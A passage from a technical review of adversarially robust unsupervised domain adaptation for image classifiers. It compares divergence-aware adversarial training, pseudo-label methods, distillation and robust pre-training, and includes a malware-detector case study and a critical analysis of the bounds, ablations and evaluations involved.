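Work on adaptation usually assumes that the ideal joint loss is small. Wang and colleagues point out that it may be larger for perturbed targets, as in the two-feature example, where an attack raised it from 0 to 0.5, so they try to control it during training. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) had earlier argued in *Transferable Adversarial Training* that aligning features can increase the ideal joint loss, because suppressing the differences between domains distorts the features. Their method instead trains the classifier on generated examples that fill the gap between the domains. It is a forerunner of divergence-aware adversarial training, but Liu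 and colleagues presented it as a way to adapt classifiers, not as a defence against attacks, and tested it on tasks such as object recognition and sentiment classification.

Computing the ideal joint loss would require training a separate classifier for every version of the extractor. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the current classifier h. The ideal joint loss is a minimum over all classifiers, so it is at most err_S(h) + err_T̃(h). Substituting this into the published bound gives the practical version:

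robust err_T(h) ≤ 3 err_S(h) + sup over T̃ of [ d_HΔH(S, T̃) + 2 err_T̃(h) ] + sampling error.

The source error now has a factor of 3, one from the original term and two from the substitution. More seriously, the right side contains twice the error on the worst perturbed target sample, and that error is, apart from sampling error, what the bound is supposed to limit. The practical version is therefore true but useless as a guarantee, since nobody can show that the right side is small without already knowing that the robust target error is small.

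It does suggest minimising the source loss, the worst-case divergence and the loss on perturbed target images. Training does not use the weights 3, 1 and 2. The source loss has a weight of 1, and Wang and colleagues tuned the other two weights between 0.1 and 10.

### One training step

Training starts from an ordinary DANN. A saved copy of this model supplies the pseudo-labels. Let f(x) be the current model's class probabilities, p(x) the discriminator's probability of "target", and D the domain loss, as before. Each step then has four parts:

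1. The program draws equal numbers of source and target images, and looks up the pseudo-label ŷ of each target image x.
2. PGD searches within ε of x for the perturbed image x̃ that maximises λ₁ log p(x̃) + λ₂ L(f(x̃), ŷ).
3. The discriminator updates its weights to lower D on the source images and the perturbed target images.
4. The extractor and label head update their weights to lower the source loss plus λ₂ L(f(x̃), ŷ) − λ₁ D.

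The term log p(x̃) is the part of −D that depends on this image. Raising it increases the probability the discriminator assigns to x̃ coming from the target. The search and the discriminator therefore both act to increase the estimated divergence, while the extractor acts to reduce it.

The method has three variants, which differ in their source images. The clean-source variant leaves them unchanged. The adversarial-source variant perturbs them with PGD to raise the classification loss on the true labels. The KL-source variant also uses PGD, but maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions on the original and perturbed images, as in TRADES.

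At regular intervals, the program compares the current model's clean target accuracy with that of the model supplying the pseudo-labels. If the current model is better, it replaces the other as the source of pseudo-labels. To estimate target accuracy in their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a held-out set of labelled target images, which made up 20% of the target data, or 10% for VisDA. They also used these images to tune every method and to decide when to stop training. They computed no gradients from the labels, but the setting is still easier than strict unsupervised adaptation, and they say it can be viewed as an upper bound on performance without such labels.

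### Why raise the divergence and then lower it?

These perturbations raise the domain divergence that the extractor then has to reduce, just as perturbations in ordinary adversarial training raise the classification loss that the model then has to reduce.

In the two-feature example, g = 50x₂ and the nonlinear extractor that matched the classes correctly are both perfect on clean data, so DANN's losses do not favour the nonlinear one. But at ε = 0.03 the worst-case divergence is 2 for g and 0 for the nonlinear extractor, so training on perturbations that raise the divergence favours the nonlinear extractor.

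With correct pseudo-labels, the target loss would favour it too. The divergence term is more useful when pseudo-labels are wrong, because it does not depend on them. It can also reveal instability before any prediction changes. Suppose all source features lie near −1 or 1, the decision boundary is at 0, and an attack moves a target feature from 1 to 0.2. The predicted class stays the same, but the label head was never trained on a labelled example near 0.2. A discriminator can easily learn that such features come only from the target, so training against it pushes the extractor to keep perturbed features close to those of labelled images.

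A poor discriminator can make the extra term harmful. PGD moves each pixel value according to the sign of the combined gradient. Suppose increasing one value would raise the weighted target loss at a rate of 0.2 but lower the weighted divergence term at a rate of 0.3. The sum is −0.1, so PGD decreases the value, which makes the image easier to classify. If the discriminator has learned little, the 0.3 is mostly noise, and the network trains on weaker attacks without improving alignment. A weak discriminator also underestimates the divergence, so the extractor may appear to have removed a gap that still exists.

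When the discriminator is very confident, with p close to 1, its gradient almost vanishes, as it does in gradient reversal. The divergence term then barely affects the perturbation, and PGD becomes an ordinary attack on the pseudo-label.

It is harder to prevent the extractor from matching each class with the wrong one. In the two-feature example, an extractor that did this also had a worst-case divergence of 0. The mistake would show up in the ideal joint loss, but the method replaces the target labels in that term with pseudo-labels. If the initial DANN has swapped the classes, its pseudo-labels are swapped too. All three training losses can then be close to their minimum while the classifier gets every target image wrong. The labelled validation images gave Wang and colleagues some protection, because a model with swapped classes would have scored badly during tuning.

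### Results on 46 pairs of domains

Wang and colleagues compared eleven training methods, counting the three variants separately, on all 46 source–target pairs. For each method and pair they tried 20 random combinations of settings (10 for VisDA), and they repeated everything three times, which required 29,700 trained models. All methods started from a pretrained DANN. One of the competitors was SRoUDA, which alternates between adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target images and updates to the model that supplies the pseudo-labels. The table gives average clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, at ε = 2/255:

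| Method | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN with source adversarial training | 71.9 / 62.7 | 51.3 / 31.2 | 68.6 / 44.4 | 57.2 / 33.2 |
| ARTUDA | 74.3 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 37.1 | 74.6 / 58.1 | 58.9 / 46.2 |
| SRoUDA | 73.7 / 68.8 | 51.3 / 38.7 | 76.1 / 64.0 | 64.7 / 51.2 |
| Divergence-aware, clean source | 78.3 / 74.4 | 56.4 / 39.6 | 85.5 / 72.6 | 78.4 / 71.3 |
| Divergence-aware, adversarial source | 77.8 / 73.9 | 55.6 / 41.6 | 84.4 / 72.2 | 77.6 / 70.6 |
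| Divergence-aware, KL source | 78.3 / 74.4 | 56.0 / 41.3 | 85.3 / 72.6 | 78.2 / 71.9 |

All three variants had higher robust accuracy than the other methods in the table on every benchmark. The best variant's lead over the strongest of them ranged from 2.9 points on Office-Home to 20.7 on VisDA. Its lead over a simpler baseline, which only trains adversarially on fixed pseudo-labels from DANN, was much smaller, between 1.0 and 5.0 points. On VisDA's usual task, from renderings to photographs, the clean-source variant and this baseline both scored 57.5%.

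Wang and colleagues tested some of the competing methods under conditions that differed from their original design. They gave every method the same data augmentation, so SRoUDA ran without its own. They also froze the batch normalisation layers, which removed an image-grouping effect that Lo and Patel had measured when designing ARTUDA. These choices make the comparison more uniform, but the competitors might have done better in their original form.

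Most of the earlier combinations reduced clean accuracy, but the clean-source variant mostly improved it. It beat an undefended DANN by 8.4 points on Digits, 4.4 on PACS and 5.4 on VisDA, and fell 1.0 short on Office-Home. Part of the gain probably comes from training on pseudo-labels, since the simpler baseline also beat DANN on the first three benchmarks.

According to the published version of the paper, the method had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on 34 of the 46 pairs and was among the top two on 43. This count favours the method somewhat, because a win by any of its three variants is included, while most competitors had only one entry. Its largest lead was from SVHN to MNIST-M, where its best variant reached 63.2% and the best competitor 49.4%. On the three pairs where it missed the top two, the targets were photographs, and baselines that used only target images did best. Wang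 and colleagues conclude that source data may not help robustness much when the source is visually simpler than the target.

The method's PGD and AutoAttack scores are close, which suggests that it does not merely hide its gradients. On Digits, for example, the clean-source variant scored 74.5% under PGD and 74.4% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy also fell to zero once the perturbations were large enough, as it should.

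With larger perturbations, robustness again conflicted with clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues repeated seven tasks at ε = 8/255. From photographs to art paintings in PACS, their method had 52.8% clean accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the undefended DANN, and 28.1% accuracy under PGD. From SVHN to MNIST, it kept 99.0% clean accuracy and 97.8% under PGD. They consider these tests less thorough because training used five PGD steps, while a sufficiently fine search would have needed at least 17.

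The method does not need a domain discriminator. On the Photo→Sketch task, Wang and colleagues replaced DANN's divergence estimate with MMD or CORAL. Under AutoAttack, the best variant reached 79.5% with DANN, 76.6% with MMD and 80.3% with CORAL, which had been the least robust of the three without a defence.

### Removing one part at a time

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the clean-source variant on three tasks. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

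| Version | SVHN→MNIST | SYN→MNIST-M | Photo→Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.2% | 66.5% | 79.5% |
| No divergence term | 90.8% | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| No target loss | 81.2% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| Pseudo-labels fixed at the start | 85.1% | 55.5% | 75.4% |
| Pseudo-labels from the current model | 95.9% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

On the task from SYN, a collection of synthetic digits, to MNIST-M, removing the divergence term lowered robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than removing the target loss did. The target loss mattered more on the other two tasks. Every change also lowered clean accuracy, so both terms also help the model adapt.

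The choice of tasks limits what these figures can show. Wang and colleagues picked the three tasks at random, but only from those on which their method had come first, where its components are likely to look useful. Constantly updated pseudo-labels worked better than fixed ones on the two digit tasks, but fixed labels did better by 7.5 points on Photo→Sketch, so Wang and colleagues' remark that updated labels work better does not hold for all three tasks.

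The 21.7-point drop probably overstates the value of the divergence term. Wang and colleagues also ran TRADES on the target images alone, with no divergence term but the same procedure for updating pseudo-labels. It reached 63.1% on SYN→MNIST-M, only 3.4 points below the full method. The gap was also 3.4 points on Photo→Sketch, and it was 1.6 points on SVHN→MNIST.

The ablation also leaves open whether perturbations should raise the divergence at all. Without the divergence term in the objective, the PGD search no longer aims to raise the divergence, and the extractor is no longer trained to lower it. A direct test would still align perturbed images but compute the perturbations from the target loss alone. ARTUDA comes close to this, since it aligns perturbed target images that it finds without using the discriminator. But it also uses a consistency term instead of pseudo-labels and a second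 alignment term for clean images, so its lower scores may have other causes.

### Malware detection

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested the method outside ordinary image classification in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* Malicious programs change over time, so a detector trained on old ones becomes less accurate. The detector in this study, AdvDA, uses a domain discriminator to align old programs with new ones. The source domain was a labelled collection with malware from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, the detector also trained on 500 labelled programs from that month, and Li and colleagues tested it on malware from the following month. Because the target programs used for training had labels, the detector didn't need pseudo-labels.

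AdvDA converts each program file into an image, and PGD perturbed that image. The evasion rate is the share of malware that passed as harmless after the attack, among samples that all the models had detected beforehand. Li and colleagues averaged the results over the five test months and three limits on false alarms. In the table below, the attack had the same ε as the training:

| Source data | Evasion, ε = 2/255 | Clean detection | Evasion, ε = 8/255 | Clean detection |
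|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 70.3% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Clean | 28.6% | 68.4% | 79.5% | 58.8% |
| Adversarial | 3.2% | 66.6% | 12.1% | 57.5% |
| KL | 3.7% | 69.0% | 15.6% | 60.1% |

All three defended versions trained on perturbed target data. Perturbing the source data as well reduced evasion at the smaller ε from 28.6% to under 4%. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, the choice of source data changed average robust accuracy on the target by at most two points. The amount of target data may explain the difference. The malware detector had only 500 target programs per month but thousands of source programs, so perturbing the source supplied many more perturbed examples. Programs from successive months may also resemble each other more than photographs resemble sketches, which would help robustness transfer from source to target.

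These results provide little evidence about the effect of the divergence term itself. Li and colleagues gave the term a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the target loss, and did not test the detector without it. They also started robust training with a new, untrained discriminator, so the divergence term could not have pointed the perturbations in a useful direction at first.

The protection depended strongly on the size of the perturbations used in training. Detectors trained at ε = 2/255 had evasion rates between 75.9% and 99.9% when the attack used 8/255. Training at 8/255 helped but lowered clean detection by 10 to 13 points. Robust training also took 3 to 4.5 times as long as training the undefended detector.

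PGD is a demanding test but not fully realistic here, because a perturbed image may not correspond to a working program. Li and colleagues therefore also used an attack that alters the program file without changing what the program does. This attack evaded the undefended detector in 12.9% of cases and detectors trained with PGD perturbations in 10.2% to 15.0%, so their robustness did not reliably carry over. Training on altered target files instead reduced the rate to 5.1% and left clean detection almost unchanged at 70.0%, but PGD still evaded that detector every time. Altering the source files as well reduced the file-altering attack's evasion rate only slightly further, to 3.2%, and clean detection fell to 31.3%.

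## Pseudo-labels and separate training stages

ARTUDA and divergence-aware adversarial training align the domains and make the classifier robust in the same training run, so their discriminators have to process perturbed images. The alternative is to first use DANN to train a classifier that works on clean target images. Its predictions can then replace the missing target labels in ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't need a discriminator.

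### Adapt, label, then train adversarially

The simplest version has three steps:

1. Train a DANN on the labelled source images and the clean target images.
2. Give every target image the DANN's prediction as its pseudo-label.
3. Run adversarial training on the target images with these labels.

The last step uses neither the discriminator nor the source images. Wang and colleagues included this baseline in their comparison on 46 pairs of domains, and they note that earlier work on robust adaptation had not tested it. The table gives average clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255:

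| Method | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on source images only | 71.5 / 61.7 | 49.7 / 29.9 | 65.7 / 47.0 | 36.2 / 28.5 |
| DANN pseudo-labels, then adversarial training | 73.8 / 68.6 | 52.7 / 39.8 | 82.0 / 69.6 | 77.7 / 69.6 |
| DANN pseudo-labels, then TRADES | 73.9 / 69.4 | 53.0 / 40.6 | 82.7 / 71.1 | 76.6 / 69.1 |
| ARTUDA | 74.3 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 37.1 | 74.6 / 58.1 | 58.9 / 46.2 |
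| SRoUDA | 73.7 / 68.8 | 51.3 / 38.7 | 76.1 / 64.0 | 64.7 / 51.2 |

The baseline reached a robust accuracy of 39.8% on Office-Home and 69.6% on both PACS and VisDA, beating the more complicated ARTUDA and SRoUDA on all three. Its lead over SRoUDA was 1.1 points on Office-Home and 18.4 on VisDA. It was slightly behind both methods on Digits. Adversarial training on source images alone gave the lowest robust accuracy on every benchmark, so the DANN's labels are useful despite their errors.

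### How wrong labels limit accuracy and spread

Suppose a DANN labels 80 of 100 target images correctly. If a robust model trained on those 100 labels reproduces all of them on both clean and perturbed images, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 80%. It can exceed 80% only if some of its predictions differ from its training labels. If 10 differ, its accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

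Whether disagreement helps depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose twenty photographs of trucks form two groups of ten similar images, and the DANN labels seven images "truck" and three "car" in the first group, but three "truck" and seven "car" in the second. A network trained on these labels that treats similar images alike will tend to learn each group's majority label, and so get all ten images right in the first group and all ten wrong in the second. In this example it is as accurate as the DANN, but if most groups have a correct majority, it will be more accurate. This may be why the baseline's clean accuracy exceeded that of an undefended DANN on Digits, PACS and VisDA.

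If the new model replaces the DANN as the source of labels, all ten images in the second group receive the label "car", including the three that previously had correct labels. The model's predictions already match these labels, so further training only makes it more confident. Discarding uncertain labels offers limited protection. A threshold of 0.9 excludes a wrong label to which the model assigns a probability of 0.6, but admits it if training on similar images later raises that probability to 0.95.

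Wang and colleagues' ablation of their method is consistent with this risk. Labels from the current model lowered accuracy on Photo→Sketch and made the results less repeatable. On SYN→MNIST-M, the standard error over three repetitions was 3.0 points, compared with 0.5 for fixed labels. One would expect this variation if early mistakes reinforce themselves in some runs but not others.

They chose to replace the labelling model only when the current one is more accurate, which is safer but relies on labelled target images. On SVHN→MNIST, this rule raised the simple baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack from 85.8% to 90.2%, and its TRADES version's accuracy from 84.7% to 96.6%.

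### SRoUDA: feedback from the source labels

Zhu, Yin and colleagues, in *SRoUDA* (2023), use the labelled source images to judge the pseudo-labels instead. Their method has two networks, a labelling model and a robust model. The labelling model first adapts to the target with MDD, using extra copies of the target images with random patches blanked out. The robust model starts as a copy of it. Training then repeats four steps:

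1. The labelling model assigns pseudo-labels to a batch of target images.
2. PGD perturbs these images, and the robust model trains on them with the pseudo-labels.
3. The program measures the robust model's loss on clean source images, using their true labels.
4. The labelling model changes its weights to reduce that loss.

The labelling model affects the loss in step 3 only through the pseudo-labels it supplied in step 1. Suppose it is undecided between "car" and "truck" for one image. If training on "truck" would lower the robust model's source loss from 0.50 to 0.48, while training on "car" would raise it to 0.51, the feedback should make the labelling model more likely to answer "truck". In general, a small training step of size μ changes the source loss by about

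−μ (g_S · g_T),

where g_S is the gradient of the robust model's source loss and g_T is the gradient of its loss on the pseudo-labelled target images. The feedback therefore favours pseudo-labels that push the robust model's weights in a direction that also helps on the source.

Pseudo-labels can be wrong. In the crosswise example of Zhao and colleagues, the source loss can be zero while every target prediction is wrong, so the feedback would not correct the labels.

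Zhu and colleagues tested SRoUDA on Office-31 with ε = 8/255 and 20-step PGD. Average clean and robust accuracies were 88.9% and 0.4% for undefended MDD, 79.8% and 53.2% for adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels, and 87.3% and 75.8% for SRoUDA. SRoUDA did worse than fixed pseudo-labels when adapting from CIFAR-10 to STL, another collection of small photographs. Its clean and robust accuracies there were 50.8% and 31.6%, compared with 58.6% and 36.9% for fixed pseudo-labels.

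It is unclear how much the feedback contributes. On the two Office-31 tasks with Amazon pictures as the target, removing the feedback lowered robust accuracy by 4.3 and 2.4 points, and removing the blanked-out patches lowered it by 6.0 and 4.3 points. However, SRoUDA led fixed pseudo-labels by only about four points on these two tasks, compared with 22 to 42 points on the other four, so the ablation does not explain most of its advantage. Wang and colleagues ran SRoUDA without the blanked-out patches, which may partly explain why it trailed the simple baseline in their table.

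The feedback is meant to improve the pseudo-labels, but their accuracy hardly rose during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that label noise may itself help robustness. A simpler explanation is that they tracked label accuracy on the transfer from the webcam to the better camera, where MDD alone already scored 100%.

### Fixed anchors from the source

Zhang, Chao and Yan reverse the order and make a source classifier robust before adapting to the target. Their class-consistent contrastive training begins with adversarial training on the source images, plus a contrastive loss on pairs of perturbed images. If D is the distance between the features of two images, the loss for the pair is

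- ½ D² if the images belong to the same class
- ½ max(0, m − D)² if they belong to different classes.

With the margin m = 10 used for digits, two images at a distance of 4 have a loss of 8 if they share a class and 18 if they do not. Images of different classes that are at least 10 apart have no loss. Training with this loss produces compact classes with wide gaps between them, which should be harder for an attacker to cross.

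This network then stops training, and its features for the source images serve as fixed anchors. A second network adapts to the target with ADDA or SRDC. During adaptation, the contrastive loss pulls the features of each target image and its perturbed copy towards the anchors of its pseudo-label's class and away from those of other classes. The clean and perturbed features move closer together because they share the same fixed anchors. Zhang, Chao and Yan argue that this stops perturbed images from pulling clean ones into the wrong class. A consistency term like the one in TRADES applies to all target images, including those without a reliable pseudo-label.

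The frozen source network supplies the first pseudo-labels, and the adapting network takes over once its predictions have become stable. Labels count only if their probability exceeds 0.90 for digits or 0.85 for Office-31. The table gives average clean accuracy on the six Office-31 tasks, followed by accuracy under 40-step PGD with ε = 0.031:

| Training | ADDA | SRDC |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3 / 0.1 | 88.9 / 0.0 |
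| Adversarial training on the source | 78.3 / 19.8 | 85.0 / 57.3 |
| The same, with target consistency | 57.1 / 46.8 | 66.7 / 52.2 |
| Class-consistent contrastive training | 81.2 / 77.9 | 87.1 / 83.8 |

The anchored loss contributed the most. When Zhang, Chao and Yan removed it from the ADDA version on the Amazon-to-webcam task, clean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 46.5% and robust accuracy from 86.4% to 37.7%. Removing the consistency term lowered each by about one point. Keeping the source network as the labelling model throughout reduced robust accuracy by 12 points, so letting the adapting network label its own training data helped in this case.

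ADDA's discriminator was active while the network learned to resist perturbations, so domain alignment and robustness do not have to be trained completely separately. The loss of clean accuracy was not always small. With ADDA, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 66.8% on the transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M. All these robust accuracies were measured with PGD alone, so they don't show how the method would perform against AutoAttack.

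### Keeping attention on the same regions

In *Toward Improving Robustness and Accuracy in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025), Soni and Dutta combine a frozen reference network with feedback from the source labels. They train a DANN and copy it twice. One copy, the anchor model, stays frozen, and the other becomes the robust classifier.

The anchor model supplies attention maps, which show how strongly a layer responds to each region of an image. An attention loss compares the anchor's map for a clean target image with the robust classifier's map for the perturbed copy, after scaling both maps to length 1. For an image with two regions, maps of (3, 4) and (6, 8) count as identical because both scale to (0.6, 0.8). A map of (4, 3) scales to (0.8, 0.6), which is a distance of 0.28 from (0.6, 0.8). The loss therefore penalises a shift of attention to other parts of the image but not a change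 in overall strength.

Each round of training has two updates. The first lowers the attention loss and the classification loss on perturbed target images, using the classifier's own confident predictions as labels. The program then measures how this update changed the loss on labelled source images. The second update uses that change as feedback on the pseudo-labels, much as SRoUDA does but without a separate labelling model. It also trains the classifier on the source labels and on consistency between its predictions for clean and perturbed images.

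On PACS at ε = 2/255, the method averaged 87.4% clean accuracy and 76.7% under 20-step PGD. The simple pseudo-label baseline had 81.9% and 70.0%, and divergence-aware adversarial training had 85.7% and 73.3%. On VisDA at ε = 8/255, Soni and Dutta report 74.3% and 62.1% for the method, 51.2% and 31.4% for the baseline, and 69.7% and 55.7% for divergence-aware training.

Refining the pseudo-labels improved robustness more than the attention maps did. On Photo→Sketch at ε = 8/255, the baseline's robust accuracy was 59.6%. The attention loss alone raised it to 63.2%, refined labels alone to 67.7%, and the two together to 74.3%. Soni and Dutta did not report AutoAttack results in their main comparisons. In the transfer from VisDA's photographs to its renderings, accuracy was 66.4% under PGD but 61.5% under an attack on the gap between class scores, so the model was somewhat less robust than the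 PGD result suggested.

Desale and colleagues use no domain discriminator. They start from CLIP, a network pretrained on images paired with text, and train its last projection layer and a new label head on clean and perturbed source images. They then add target images with confident pseudo-labels, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.765 and then to 0.7 to include less certain images. They report higher robust accuracy than earlier methods on Office-Home, PACS and VisDA, but CLIP's extensive pretraining may account for part of the gain.

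### Disentangled distillation

Huang and colleagues proposed the strictest separation, disentangled distillation, to avoid the conflict they call entanglement. An existing method such as CDAN first produces an adapted teacher model, whose weights then stay fixed. A student network with the same structure then learns to match the teacher's output on each clean target image, whether the student receives that image or a perturbed copy. This second stage uses no discriminator and no source images.

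Let t(x) and s(x) be the class probabilities of the teacher and the student. For each target image x with perturbed copy x̃, the student minimises the sum of two losses:

- perturbed loss: (1 − H(x)) · KL(t(x), s(x̃))
- clean loss: (1 − H(x)) · KL(t(x), s(x)) + the mean squared difference between the two networks' features for x.

The weight 1 − H(x) depends on the teacher's uncertainty. H is the entropy of its prediction, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

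H(x) = −(1/log c) · Σₖ tₖ(x) log tₖ(x),

where c is the number of classes. With two classes, a prediction of 50% and 50% has a weight of 0, so the student ignores it. A prediction of 90% and 10% has a weight of 0.53, and one of 99% and 1% has a weight of 0.92. The weighting reduces the influence of hesitant mistakes, but a confident mistake counts almost fully.

The theory behind the method is a bound with three terms. If the student errs on a perturbed image, then either it disagrees with the teacher's answer on the clean image or the teacher is wrong. The same holds when the student errs on a clean image. Writing t and s for the predicted classes and adding the two inequalities gives

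P[s(x̃) ≠ y] + P[s(x) ≠ y] ≤ P[s(x̃) ≠ t(x)] + P[s(x) ≠ t(x)] + 2 P[t(x) ≠ y].

The first two terms on the right are the rates at which the student disagrees with the teacher on perturbed and on clean images. The third is twice the teacher's clean error. If the teacher misclassifies 12% of clean images and the student disagrees with it on 3% of perturbed and 1% of clean images, the student's error rates on perturbed and clean images add up to at most 28%.

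Huang and colleagues state the bound for an ideal target classifier and use the adapted model as an approximation, but the argument works for any teacher, so the approximation is unnecessary. The first two terms can be estimated during training without target labels. Training cannot increase the third term, the teacher's error, because the teacher is frozen. However, the bound does not limit that error, which still depends on how well the original adaptation worked.

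Freezing the teacher only partly separates the two goals, because the student's clean and perturbed predictions still come from the same weights. The clean loss balances the two goals. Removing it on two Office-31 tasks lowered average clean accuracy from 82.7% to 66.4% and robust accuracy from 82.0% to 54.3%.

### The near-equality of clean and robust accuracy

On Office-31, distillation from CDAN gave 88.0% clean accuracy and 87.4% under iterative FGSM, compared with 88.2% and 34.7% without a defence. Taken at face value, these numbers mean the student is almost completely robust and loses almost no clean accuracy.

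The attack was the coarse one described earlier, with ε = 0.1 and steps of 0.05. Huang and colleagues do not state which network supplied the gradients in testing, but they define the attack as raising the loss of "the UDA classifier", which suggests the teacher. This was a direct white-box attack if the gradients came from the student, but if they came from the teacher, the test shows only that perturbations made for one network rarely fool another that was trained to resist them.

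Huang and colleagues used all target images for both robust training and testing. This made their result easier to achieve, because the student had already been trained on perturbed versions of the test images. Zhang, Chao and Yan split each target domain in half to avoid this overlap.

Under AutoAttack, the student scored 84.9% on Office-31, compared with 12.5% for the undefended CDAN. This is strong evidence only if AutoAttack targeted the student directly, which the Office-Home results call into question. On two Office-Home tasks, the student's accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than on clean images (67.2% against 66.2% from art to product pictures, and 72.1% against 71.8% from art to photographs). A standard AutoAttack evaluation cannot produce this on a single network, because it counts an image as correct only if the network also classifies the original correctly. Perturbations computed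 on the teacher could produce it, as could clean and attacked scores from different training runs. If the teacher was the target, the comparison with CDAN is unequal, because only CDAN faced an attack on its own weights.

The near-equality disappears on DomainNet. On the sketch-to-photograph task, a student with an MCC teacher had 52.0% clean accuracy and 48.7% under iterative FGSM, but only 14.6% under AutoAttack. Over the twenty DomainNet tasks that Huang and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, distillation averaged 38.1% clean and 18.0% robust accuracy, while SRoUDA averaged 29.7% and 18.8%. On this benchmark, the frozen teacher preserved clean accuracy better than SRoUDA's changing labels, but did not make the model more robust than SRoUDA did.

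## Robust pre-training and robust margins between domains

ImageNet has correct labels for over a million photographs, so a network can learn robustness there before it adapts to an unlabelled target. Awais and colleagues used this approach, called robust pre-training, to produce the adversarially trained starting network in their comparison of alignment methods. Earlier studies had preserved robustness by freezing the feature extractor and training only a new final layer. Adaptation changes the extractor too, so the robustness might not have lasted, but much of it did.

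Robust pre-training lowered clean accuracy on VisDA from 74.23% to 68.00% for CDAN and from 61.79% to 42.24% for DAN. Stronger perturbations in pre-training lowered clean accuracy further, with little gain in robustness. With ε at 2, 4 and 8 (presumably in units of 1/255), DANN's clean accuracy on VisDA was 70.30%, 65.79% and 63.45%, while its robust accuracy stayed between 36.56% and 38.21%. Pre-training on much weaker perturbations helped adaptation, raising clean accuracy from 71.34% to 72.81% for DANN and from 72.20% to 75.64% for MDD.

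### Robust feature adaptation

Awais and colleagues thought that a strongly robust network was a poor starting point because its clean accuracy was low. Their 2021 method, robust feature adaptation (RFA), starts from a weakly robust ResNet-50, trained with an ε of 1, and uses more robust networks only as teachers. It picks one of four frozen teachers at random for each batch. Two of them were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and two against perturbations with a limited total length (the ℓ2 norm).

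RFA matches the outputs of the network's intermediate blocks. It leaves out the final class scores, because the teachers learned ImageNet's classes and not those of the adaptation task. Let each row of a matrix Q hold one block's output for one of the b images in a batch. The product QQᵀ compares every image with every other, and dividing each row by its length gives a similarity matrix G. The loss for that block is

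(1/b²) · ‖G_teacher − G_student‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between entries. RFA adds these losses over the blocks to the usual classification and alignment losses.

Suppose a teacher's features for two images are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the student's are (0, 2) and (2, 0). The two images have a similarity of 0 in both networks, so the loss is 0 even though the features differ. If the student gives both images the features (1, 0), the loss is 0.29. Allowing the features to differ matters because the student already has its own, perhaps in a different order. When Awais and colleagues penalised squared differences between the features directly, CDAN's robust accuracy on VisDA was 1.76%, compared with 43.49% with the similarity loss.

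RFA needs no perturbations during adaptation, because the teachers were already trained on them and it compares features only on clean images. The comparison needs no labels, so RFA can use both domains. But a loss on clean images, like DANN's objective, doesn't measure how features change under perturbation, so much of the student's robustness has to come from its starting weights. With MDD on VisDA, starting the student from a weakly robust network instead of an ordinary one raised robust accuracy from 7.63% to 40.61%.

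The table gives clean accuracy on VisDA, followed by accuracy under 20-step PGD with ε = 3:

| Method | Ordinary start | Robust start | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 43.1 / 0.0 | 25.7 / 6.6 | 44.7 / 11.1 |
| DANN | 71.3 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 38.2 | 65.3 / 34.1 |
| DAN | 61.8 / 0.0 | 42.2 / 22.1 | 55.7 / 21.6 |
| CDAN | 74.2 / 0.0 | 68.0 / 41.7 | 72.0 / 43.5 |
| JAN | 63.7 / 0.0 | 55.1 / 32.2 | 63.0 / 32.8 |
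| MDD | 72.2 / 4.0 | 67.7 / 39.5 | 72.9 / 47.7 |

Awais and colleagues cite CDAN's rise in robust accuracy from 0% to 43.49% as an example of RFA's effect, but starting from a robustly pre-trained network accounts for 41.67 points of it. RFA did more for clean accuracy, raising it over the robust start by 4 points for CDAN and 13 for DAN. For DANN, it lowered robust accuracy by 4 points. Only MDD and the source-only model gained more than two points on both measures from RFA. The comparison is a little unfair to RFA, because the figures for the robust start are the best from several pre-trained networks. All these robust accuracies were measured with PGD, without AutoAttack.

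RFA also worked in domain generalisation. On PACS, it raised average robust accuracy from 0.64% to 44.38% but lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. Later work kept the robust pre-training but resumed perturbing target images during adaptation.

### The robust margin disparity discrepancy

TAROT ("transferring adversarially robust training") combines robust pre-training, pseudo-labels and alignment. Yang and colleagues derived it by extending the margin disparity discrepancy (MDD) to perturbed target images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced MDD in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*.

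Let f_k(x) be the score that a classifier f gives to class k. The margin of class y is its lead over the best other class:

M_f(x, y) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x).

If the scores are 3.0 for "car", 2.2 for "truck" and 0.5 for "bus", the margin of "car" is 0.8 and the margin of "truck" is −0.8. The margin loss Φ converts this lead into a penalty:

- Φ(m) = 1 if m ≤ 0
- Φ(m) = 1 − m/ρ if m is between 0 and ρ
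- Φ(m) = 0 if m ≥ ρ.

With ρ = 2, the penalty is 0.6 if the correct answer is "car" and 1 if it is "truck". The margin loss thus gives every mistake the full penalty of 1 and correct answers with a narrow lead a smaller penalty.

Robust disparity, as defined earlier, is the share of inputs on which an opponent's answer to the original differs from f's answer to the worst nearby input. Replacing that yes-or-no count with the margin loss gives the robust margin disparity. For an opponent that assigns class h′(x) to the original x, it is

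rdisp(h′, f) = E over x of [ max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of Φ(M_f(x̃, h′(x))) ].

Write disp(h′, f) for the same quantity without perturbations, where x̃ = x. The robust margin disparity discrepancy is

d_rob(f) = sup over h′ of [ rdisp_T(h′, f) − disp_S(h′, f) ].

It is large if some opponent agrees with f on clean source images but disagrees with f's answers on perturbed target images.

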